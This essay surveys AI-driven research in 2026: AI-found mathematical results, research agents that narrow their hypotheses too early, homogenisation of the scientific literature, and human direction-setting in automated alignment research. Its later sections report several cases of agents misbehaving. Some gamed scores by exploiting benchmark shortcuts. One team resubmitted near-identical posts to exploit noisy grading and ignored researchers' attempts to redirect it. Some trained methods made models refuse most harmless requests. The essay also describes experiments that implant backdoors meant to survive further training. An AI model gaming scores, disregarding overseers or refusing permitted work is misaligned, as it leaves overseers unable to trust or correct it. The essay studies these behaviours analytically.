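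A map can be reversible near every point without being reversible overall. When a string is wound several times around one groove in a post, neighbouring points on the string lie over different parts of the groove, but points a full turn apart lie over the same part. The conjecture, which Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new, was that polynomials can't wrap around like this if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This is easy to see with one variable, since a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

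On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three variables. He found it with Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. So a person picked the problem, which was already famous.

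Tao notes that the example is extremely quick to verify. One computes the determinant and then finds two inputs with the same output. He also notes that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. Something must have guided the search, but it's hard to say what. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, point out that the map came with no explanation. They found simple properties that account for which products of variables appear in it, but not for the numbers in front of them. The counterexample is clearly new, but it's still unknown whether it came from a new method.

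### An algorithm that nobody can use

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives mathematicians more to study, because it comes with a full algorithm. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables. Trying all the choices for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps.

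Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Researchers then used it to argue that many other problems are hard too. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

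2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which the hypothesis had ruled out, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the fraction is 1 for 2¹⁶ variables, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

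The answer was surprising because so much work had assumed the opposite, but the method may be less unusual. Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) a day after OpenAI's announcement, and an internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October, before that announcement. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification a month later.

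Proofs often get shorter once people know they exist, so this doesn't show that the idea was easy to find, though it does suggest that it could be found with existing theory. Perhaps few people had looked, since someone who believes a hypothesis has little reason to spend a year trying to disprove it. A company that can give a model a few hours on each of thousands of problems loses little by trying the side that seems unlikely. Some surprising answers may come from this willingness to try, not from an unusual way of thinking.

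### How new were the methods?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so there was usually no team of agents that could converge on the same ideas.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples. A long search can sometimes turn up a counterexample, but most of the other 294 results needed a general argument. Leech and colleagues also assess the originality of some individual proofs, and they don't always judge the proofs of more important results to be more original.

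One example concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at each edge. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues summarise the originality of the method with another mathematician's phrase, "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The proof contains a new sieve (a technique for filtering sets of numbers), but its manuscript presents the main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

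The proof on Hilbert's tenth problem departs further from earlier attempts. The problem is whether a single algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by using a particular kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody found such a formula. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

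Roman Sauer gives the most specific account of where a method came from in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of systems. The model used this technique and two papers that build on it to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as problems can be. He calls the solutions "deeply creative".

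Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that model-written research ideas connect separate literatures far more often than human ones do, and this was a large part of what made those ideas formulaic. In Sauer's example, however, a connection of the same general kind solved two hard problems. Connections between distant fields are easy to propose and usually lead nowhere, so it matters a great deal whether something tests them, as a proof does.

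In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in all 372 results could use them for many new things. But he wrote this within days of the release, when nobody could have studied more than a few of the papers closely.

The release also included a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, which Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). None of the results brings mathematicians closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he still believes settling it will need new techniques that AI won't find on its own. He also admits that he didn't foresee AI finding proofs so soon and has given up predicting what it will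 prove next.

### When a mathematician steers

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 seems to have involved more human guidance. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) reads Alpöge's announcement as a tribute to Claude and a record of interaction between "man and machine". He considers Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at "sculpting AI to prove new theorems", but doesn't know how much of this success comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power.

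That makes it hard to say who came up with the method. If Alpöge chose the approach and Claude worked out the details, the proof is weak evidence that a model can find an unconventional direction. If Claude suggested the approach and Alpöge recognised its value, the evidence is much stronger, though it would also show that human taste still mattered.

The same doubt applies to results that needed only one prompt, because a prompt can include a lot of direction, such as a hint that a conjecture is false or the name of a technique from another field. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so nobody outside the company can check what the model was told for the others.

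### Research questions with no automatic check

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but most research questions have no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two open-ended machine learning questions, each from a different paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet public. An agent researched each question and wrote a paper, which one of the original authors then reviewed.

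Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up. Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test in the natural sciences, but it lacks this protection because it used published work.

One question was how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. The questions contained no hints about promising approaches. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for model fees, its own budget for graphics processors and full access to the web.

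Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, interesting, and similar to their own early approaches. This suggests the agents were competent, but it also means they started where trained researchers would. The human authors then had months to improve on those ideas.

The agents narrowed their work almost immediately. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration over three methods. It got some encouraging early results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days defending a negative conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues explain that this leads to weak papers because the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, dropped it when the test failed, and continued down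 the list until they were left with the least ambitious idea.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noticed during the run that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither a leaderboard nor a team could have caused this. The pattern resembles score-climbing, where an untuned method loses to a tuned one, but here the agent rejected each idea after a test too weak to show whether the idea was wrong.

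An AI reviewer also read the agents' drafts repeatedly, raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims. They could have handed the question to a new agent with no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. The agent working on tables lost its conversation 14 times because of a software fault, but each time it returned to its own project files and continued in the same direction.

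Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Neither agent had spent half of its model budget. The reviewers did find a few minor results interesting. Training a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. The reviewer gave that paper 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark in any category.

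Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and this system failed in much the same way. However, the study covered only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered the questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Several stronger models have appeared since, and nobody has published the same test on them.

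### The failures behind the successes

Published results usually leave out failed attempts, so they make a system look more inventive than it normally is. OpenAI is unusual in reporting how many problems its model tried, which was about 4,000. The model produced results on 372 of them (9%) and, by OpenAI's count, fully solved about 63% of those 372, or about 6% of the total. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

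OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts used as much, each problem with a result took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro (4,000 × 3 / 372). That is still very little computing for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

The success rate depends heavily on which problems the model is given. The mathematician Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, complains that OpenAI hasn't explained how it selected them. In *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari passes on a rumour that the company tried about 500 problems to get an earlier set of ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. He warns that he doesn't know how well informed his source is.

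The missing attempts matter more than the missing percentage for judging how conventional the model is. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten problems, all of which the model solved. On the other 3,600 or so, it may have tried one standard technique after another. A model that took a conventional approach to nine problems out of ten could still produce hundreds of surprising proofs.

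Selection is an even larger problem where the test is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana AI avoided this problem by disclosing that it had sent three papers to a 2025 workshop and that one scored high enough to get in.

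By the same arithmetic, the rejections on the two NeurIPS questions are by themselves poor evidence that open-ended research is harder for AI than mathematics. If agents succeeded on 9% of open-ended questions, as OpenAI's model did on mathematical ones, they would fail on both questions 82% of the time. The logs are better evidence because they record the agents dropping promising ideas after weak tests and ignoring good criticism.

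### What a hard problem rules out

The mathematical results show that AI systems can do more than repeat familiar approaches, but they are weaker evidence about what the systems do by default. Specialists have usually tried the standard methods on a famous open problem, so a successful proof has to contain something they missed, even if it is only a longer calculation. Conventional attempts on such problems usually fail and don't appear among the results, however often a model makes them.

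A clear goal and an automatic test aren't enough to lead agents to unusual methods. The agents in the April and August alignment experiments had both, and most of their methods were still simple or close to published work. This may be because familiar methods scored well in those experiments, so the agents could make steady progress by refining them, whereas an attempted proof with a gap gets no credit. If this is right, the best way to get unusual methods from a research agent is to give it problems on which the usual ones are known to fail.

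OpenAI or Anthropic could test whether unconventional solutions come from the problem or from making many attempts, using a few problems that their models have already solved. They would give a model the same problem several hundred times, sort the attempts by approach and see which ones succeeded. If mostly rare approaches succeeded, the model would usually be conventional and would need many attempts to find an unusual approach. If most attempts used the same unusual approach, it would be a result of the problem itself. The test should include a model that hasn't seen the published solution.

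New questions are the hardest kind of novelty to find in this record. People posed the hypotheses and conjectures that AI systems settled in 2026, in some cases decades earlier. Tang and Yang found a new question in only about a tenth of AI-written ideas. Nicholas Williams, also writing in Proofs and Prompts, notes that mathematicians have to work out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". A computer can't check a conjecture for importance the way it checks a proof for errors. Other researchers often take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, so if an AI system posed an important one in 2026, people may not have recognised it yet.

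## Is the scientific literature becoming more uniform?

Even if every agent team narrowed, the scientific literature might stay broad, because different teams could settle on different things. The literature could also narrow without any agents, if enough people chased the same topics. Growing similarity among the questions, methods or conclusions of many researchers is called homogenisation, and it could show up in published papers in several ways:

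| Sign | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Fewer topics | Compare how widely equal numbers of papers spread |
| Repeated pairings of method and problem | Count the share of papers that use the commonest pairings |
| Fewer negative findings | Count the abstracts that report an absent effect |
| Citations to fewer works | Work out what share goes to the most cited papers |
| Shared errors | Give separate groups the same data and see whether their mistakes coincide |

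Comparisons of topic coverage need equal numbers of papers because a larger literature naturally covers more topics. Science can cover more topics in total even as each thousand papers covers fewer.

### Papers that use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers mostly develop AI methods instead of applying them.

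The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. Its F1 score against experts' labels was 0.875, where 1 would mean finding every AI paper with no false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI without mentioning it in a title or abstract count as non-users.

The scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted AI first, which could explain these differences. The advantage in papers and citations remained in a comparison of scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of that problem but probably not all of it.

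To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues sampled 1,000 papers that used AI from a field and averaged their embeddings. They defined "knowledge extent" as the distance from that average to the most distant paper in the sample. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers that didn't use AI. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and the difference was in the same direction in all six disciplines. Knowledge extent depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but a second measure supports the result. Papers that used AI also had lower entropy, meaning they were more bunched together.

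The paper's abstract describes this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics scientists study. I think that goes too far, because the study compares two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. Papers that share any tool probably resemble each other. For example, a thousand papers that use electron microscopes would probably cover fewer topics than a thousand drawn from all of biology. Adding narrow papers to a literature also doesn't remove the topics already in it. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total, so they could noticeably narrow science only by drawing people away from other work, and the comparison doesn't show how often that happened.

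Hao and colleagues also measured follow-on engagement, or how often papers that cite the same work cite each other. Ten papers that cite one work form 45 pairs, so if nine pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, which would leave about seven linked pairs in this example. The researchers describe "lonely crowds" that gather around popular topics without building on each other's work. In their data, the closest pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were 76.5% closer than the closest pairs that did, so some groups may have been duplicating work without knowing it.

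Low engagement may also have a more benign explanation. If a tool is useful in many unrelated fields, its users have little reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the papers that cite an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics (3.46% wider) than those that cite other papers.

Citations were also distributed more unevenly among AI papers than among other papers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper gets them all, was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for other papers.

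Most of this AI use predates research agents. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional networks, which classify data or make predictions from it but don't propose research questions. The researchers call their analysis of generative AI preliminary.

### How scientists can gain while science narrows

Suppose 100 scientists each work on a different topic and write one paper a year. Forty of them then move to five new topics with plenty of data, where AI lets each write three papers a year. The group's annual output rises from 100 papers to 180, but the number of topics it covers falls from 100 to 65. The 40 who moved have tripled their output, and nobody has made an unreasonable choice. The same problem arises in Kitcher's model of the chemists, where the incentive is a prize rather than career advancement.

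Hao and colleagues find some support for this explanation. AI use was concentrated in areas with abundant data and was almost unrelated to an area's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. They expect scientists to neglect questions such as how natural phenomena originate, for which data are often scarce. *The Thrill of Surprise*, from co-author James Evans's research group at the University of Chicago, blames local incentives that reward scientists for optimising what they already know.

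### What changed after ChatGPT

Alongside their survey of scientists, Bao and colleagues analyzed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science published between 2010 and 2025. They used a classifier to check every sentence of each abstract for null statements, such as a report that a treatment made no difference. They found none in 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts.

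That percentage had been falling, perhaps because of reforms such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data. It rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more sharply in medicine.

For each field and year, the researchers also calculated a centre (the average embedding of the field's papers) and a radius (the papers' average distance from that centre). After 2022 the centres moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before. The radius in medicine grew briefly and then shrank. Only the shrinking radius is evidence of narrowing, because a field can change its subject and stay just as broad.

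Bao and colleagues call the analysis descriptive, and the timing fits several explanations. AI models might be leading scientists away from null hypotheses, which the models rarely propose. AI might also steer scientists towards questions with a lot of data, where large samples make non-significant results less common. Or people might be writing abstracts differently. To test this last explanation, the researchers told a model to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, and the proportion of null statements stayed the same. But a chatbot asked to write an abstract from scratch could still leave out a null result.

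ChatGPT also changed what people write about. In *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026) complain that generative AI increasingly dominates conferences, journals and funding calls in the social and behavioural sciences. Thousands of papers about chatbots would move a field's centre even if their authors never used one. In medicine, the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is another possible cause, because so many researchers had been working on one disease and then stopped.

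A better test would compare authors who adopted language models with similar authors who didn't, before and after adoption. That requires knowing who used the models, and few authors disclose it.

### Narrowing before language models

Concern about narrowing is much older than ChatGPT. In 2008, Evans published a paper on electronic publication and the narrowing of scholarship, and in 2021 Chu and Evans published one on slowed progress in large fields. *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026) reports that Hao's team began its work partly because other researchers had documented a decline in disruptive discoveries. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* argues that language models mostly make old problems worse, especially the tendency of research to become a genre.

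Computer science is the clearest example of a field that began narrowing before chatbots. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, it compared how often each term appeared in random pairs of papers. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. In computer science, the average distance fell almost in a straight line from 2015, as the field gathered around deep learning. Chatbots can't have started this fall, because it predates them, and they don't seem to have sped it up, because it slowed slightly after 2021.

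Mathematics and physics hardly changed. Standard passages about licences, data sharing and authors' roles caused much of the sharp narrowing that appeared in the health and life sciences after 2022, although the pattern was what one would expect if language models were responsible. When the researchers removed 105 of these phrases, most of the narrowing disappeared.

This doesn't refute the smaller radius that Bao and colleagues found in medicine, because they used titles and abstracts, which contain little of that standard text. But their embeddings may reflect writing style as well as topic. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared papers before and after an AI model rewrote them to suit an AI reviewer, and the average similarity of the papers' embeddings rose by 6.5%. If medical authors increasingly write with the same chatbots, the embeddings of their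 abstracts could become more similar even if their topics stay as varied as before.

The flat lines for mathematics and physics aren't conclusive either, because an average over random pairs of papers can miss a large loss of specialised topics. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally common topics, with a distance of 0.8 between papers on the same topic and 1 between papers on different topics. Two random papers share a topic once in 1,000 pairs, so the average distance is 0.9998. If half the topics disappeared, the average would fall only to 0.9996, a change almost invisible on a graph.

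### Scientific monocultures

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI could turn science into a monoculture, like a field with only one crop, which is efficient but can be destroyed by a single pest. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools, and in a monoculture of knowers, the tools replace people with different backgrounds and points of view.

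Messeri and Crockett give a precedent, unrelated to AI, for a convenient tool changing what scientists study. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to run online. Messeri and Crockett worry most that scientists won't notice when AI narrows their research. The many new findings could convince scientists that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones that AI can test.

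Monocultures also make shared errors more likely. Suppose five groups study the same question and each has a 20% chance of making a particular mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three groups make it is about 6%. If all five rely on one tool that has a 20% chance of making the mistake, the chance that they all get it wrong is 20%, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look well established.

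Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, looked for this kind of uniformity in data analysis. In an earlier study, 73 human teams had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, and compared their analyses with those of 20 of the human teams. Codex tried about as many statistical models as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

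The runs still showed signs of shared habits, though. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of its runs. On a combined measure of support for social policy, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction, probably because they built the measure from a more uniform set of survey questions. Nobody knows whose measure is better, so this difference doesn't prove a shared error. Instructions had a much larger effect on the conclusions. With a prompt to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code endorsed it in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while its estimates hardly changed. If many groups used software with the same slanted prompt, they could all reach the same unsupported conclusion even if their analyses varied.

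*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when shared advice does harm. Each simulated team makes a series of yes-or-no decisions about its research, and the value of each decision depends on some of the others. A team can change a decision on its own, copy a more successful neighbour or ask an AI system, which advises on only some of the decisions.

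An AI system that gives every team the same advice helps only when the part of the problem it advises on is fairly separate from the rest and teams consult it moderately often. Otherwise, the teams converge too early and end up with worse solutions. Advice that accounts for a team's other decisions helps in a much wider range of cases.

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation study, found that even tailored advice did harm when researchers asked for it very often. Late in the search, the AI system had little useful advice left to give, and researchers who consulted it gave up turns they could have used to explore. A community in which only half the researchers had AI did better. The advice was also unrealistically good, because the AI system tried every combination of the decisions it controlled and knew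 exactly how well each would work.

### Agents that read agent-written papers

Real models may give much more uniform advice than that. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which papers 11 models from three companies cite. Each prompt showed a model 30 papers, drawn at random from a pool of 120 on one machine-learning topic, and asked for a short article citing at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the author names, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts so that the models couldn't rely on reputation.

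The 12 most popular papers received 23% to 30% of a model's citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. Models from different companies tended to cite mostly the same papers, and even the best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration. Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their choices looked random. Experts may have more varied preferences, but careless choices would also look random, and one person did 41 of the experts' 53 prompts.

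The researchers then repeated the task, adding the models' articles to the pool after each round. By the last round, the 120 real papers made up 8.3% of the pool and received 15.6% of the citations. The models' preferences stayed equally strong, but the real papers they applied to made up a shrinking share of the pool. A feedback loop in the real literature could behave differently because well-cited papers become easier to find and developers train new models on recent text, neither of which the experiment included.

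Bao and colleagues describe a feedback loop that makes null hypotheses rarer. Models propose few of them, probably in part because scientists publish few. Scientists who use those models then publish even fewer, and the next models learn from those papers.

How far this would go depends on how many of the ideas still come from people. Suppose 1% of human papers propose a null hypothesis, and each new generation of models proposes one a third as often as the literature it learned from. If models supply the ideas for every paper, the share falls to 0.33%, then 0.11%, and keeps falling towards zero. If they supply half the ideas, it levels off at 0.6%, because the other half still come from people. The 0.6% figure assumes that people's ideas don't change as the literature does, which is probably too optimistic. Agents that run experiments could also weaken the loop, since their results add information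 that wasn't in the papers they read.

### Could AI open up neglected topics?

The strongest evidence against general narrowing comes from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. This comparison is better evidence of cause than a trend after ChatGPT's release, because both groups were studied over the same years and AlphaFold added much more information about the first.

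Hao and colleagues found that AI draws scientists towards areas with plenty of data, but AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. Whether AI narrows research may therefore depend on whether it analyses existing data or supplies missing data. The shift in research after AlphaFold hasn't reached early-stage drug development so far, so making information easier to get doesn't automatically change where people do applied work.

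Agents could have a similar effect by making research cheaper. A question that would never win a grant may still be worth a few dollars of computing. But lower costs broaden science only if someone chooses to study neglected questions. If everyone spends the savings on more studies of popular topics, agents will make the crowding worse.

Concentration may also be a sign of progress. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and reach solid answers to central questions sooner. Computer scientists concentrated on deep learning because it worked, much as Li's agents settled on one vision model. Li could check the agents' choice against random configurations, but there is no way to test how computer science would have developed over the past decade if more people had worked on the topics the field left.

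## Which decisions still depend on human researchers?

Agents could make neglected questions cheap to study, but someone still has to pick the questions. That choice is one part of direction-setting, which also includes deciding how to measure success, where to start, when to change course and which results to keep. People and agents divided these decisions as follows in three of the experiments described earlier:

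| Decision | Wen and colleagues, April | Chen and colleagues, August | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People | People |
| Measure of success | People | People | People |
| Starting approach | People for one team, agents for the other | People in some runs, agents in others | Agents |
| Changes of course | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Results to keep | Agents during the run, people for follow-up tests | Agents during the run, people for the final selection rule | Agents |

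People chose the problem and the measure of success in all three experiments, so none of them can show how well an agent would make those choices.

### Choosing problems that agents can score

Chen and colleagues picked alignment failures that a deployed model might plausibly show, but the benchmarks also limited their choice. Before training, the target model had to score between 5% and 90% on every benchmark, because a higher score would leave little to improve and a model with a lower one might lack some basic ability. The researchers also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it.

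Some important problems are hard to score. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, and that others may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each measurement slow and expensive. If a laboratory gives agents only the problems it can score, work on those will speed up and the rest will fall behind, even if nobody thinks the rest matter less.

Wen and colleagues hope instead that if agents take over the well-specified problems, researchers will have more time for the vague and risky ones that most need human judgement. That depends on researchers moving to those problems, and the agents' quick results may tempt them to stay where progress is easy to see.

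### How a score sets a direction

An agent told only to raise a score still has a research direction, because it keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the others. Over many cycles, the score determines which kinds of method remain.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the score is too narrow. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document or other data, and saw scores from a single benchmark instead of the usual several. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the team never saw, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, meaning the training made the model worse there. A plain average of the three is 20%, which looks like modest progress, but the geometric mean, which the researchers used in the main runs, would be zero.

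The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, using a different benchmark to score each team. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when the researchers tried each team's winning method on three benchmarks that team hadn't used, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1.

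The easiest way to block more harmful requests is to refuse more requests overall, so the researchers disqualified methods that refused too many harmless ones. On one benchmark, the disqualified methods closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29%. In the most extreme case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without this check, an overcautious model would probably have led the leaderboard, though nobody had asked the agents for one.

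Even the broader measure in the main runs could miss damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. A method failed if the damage was clear, but the test was small enough that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. The winning methods lowered this ability on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance. If the results were independent, drops on all ten would happen by chance about one time in a thousand, but they aren't quite independent because some runs started from the same model. The agents therefore probably traded away some instruction-following for a higher score.

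Choosing a measure also involves guessing how agents will exploit it. Wen and colleagues built three datasets but ran the search only on chat replies, because agents found shortcuts on the other two. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, the agents grouped solutions by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct answers. The researchers had created this coding shortcut by collecting solutions from many models to avoid favouring any one model's style.

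### When agents make their own measure

Researchers at Arcadia Impact, who study automated alignment research, describe a case where agents took over choosing the measure. Their teams of four to six Claude agents usually work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. A hidden test scores every finding, and a leaderboard ranks them.

One team of agents had to give a model a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. The team's methods reached the top score almost immediately. The agents then wrote harder tests and used them to find backdoors that random further training didn't remove. Arcadia's researchers consider this by far the most successful of the three cases they describe. When they repeated the run, a second team tried equivalent strategies, also concluded that the score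 had reached its limit, and also built stronger tests, so running a second team won't necessarily produce a different approach.

According to the researchers, agents who could no longer raise the score were free to pursue the task's purpose. Another possible explanation is that the purpose was unusually clear. Anyone who wants a backdoor to survive further training can make the test harder by training the model more aggressively, but a problem like deception has no such obvious next step. Arcadia could distinguish between these explanations by giving a team a task with an easy score but a vaguer goal.

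### Where to start

The choice of starting approach is the strongest candidate for leaving to agents, because guided and unguided teams scored about the same in the August study. Experts also sometimes misjudge which approaches will work. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. Picking one direction for a whole team may therefore exclude the best one, whereas researchers can give each agent a different direction without knowing in advance which is best.

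Agents did much worse when they had to match a recent human invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' models had not been exposed to the paper that introduced it. The agents could run and measure experiments, but their best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

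The comparison disadvantages the agents, because researchers mostly publish their successes, and many people with the same task and budget might not have matched the paper either. It also covers only one invention. Giving some agents a one-sentence hint would show whether they lacked the right starting idea or couldn't develop it.

### Changing course during a run

Another of Arcadia's teams had an open-ended writing task in which agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. A language model graded the posts. After about 150 submissions, the content had barely changed. The agents had found that the grades were noisy, so they kept resubmitting almost the same text to get a high one by chance. The researchers tried to redirect them, but the agents prioritised the score.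 A second attempt with a different model, more time and no intervention had much the same result.

The agents may have seemed stubborn because their instructions conflicted. The original prompt told them to maximise the score, and later messages asked them to do good science. Changing or removing the score might have worked better than sending another message. Arcadia's researchers also suspect that asking for evidence on only one side encouraged the agents to misbehave.

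Restarting an agent helped for a while. In the second attempt, one agent restarted with an empty conversation and began collecting data from a forum for alignment researchers instead of resubmitting posts. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

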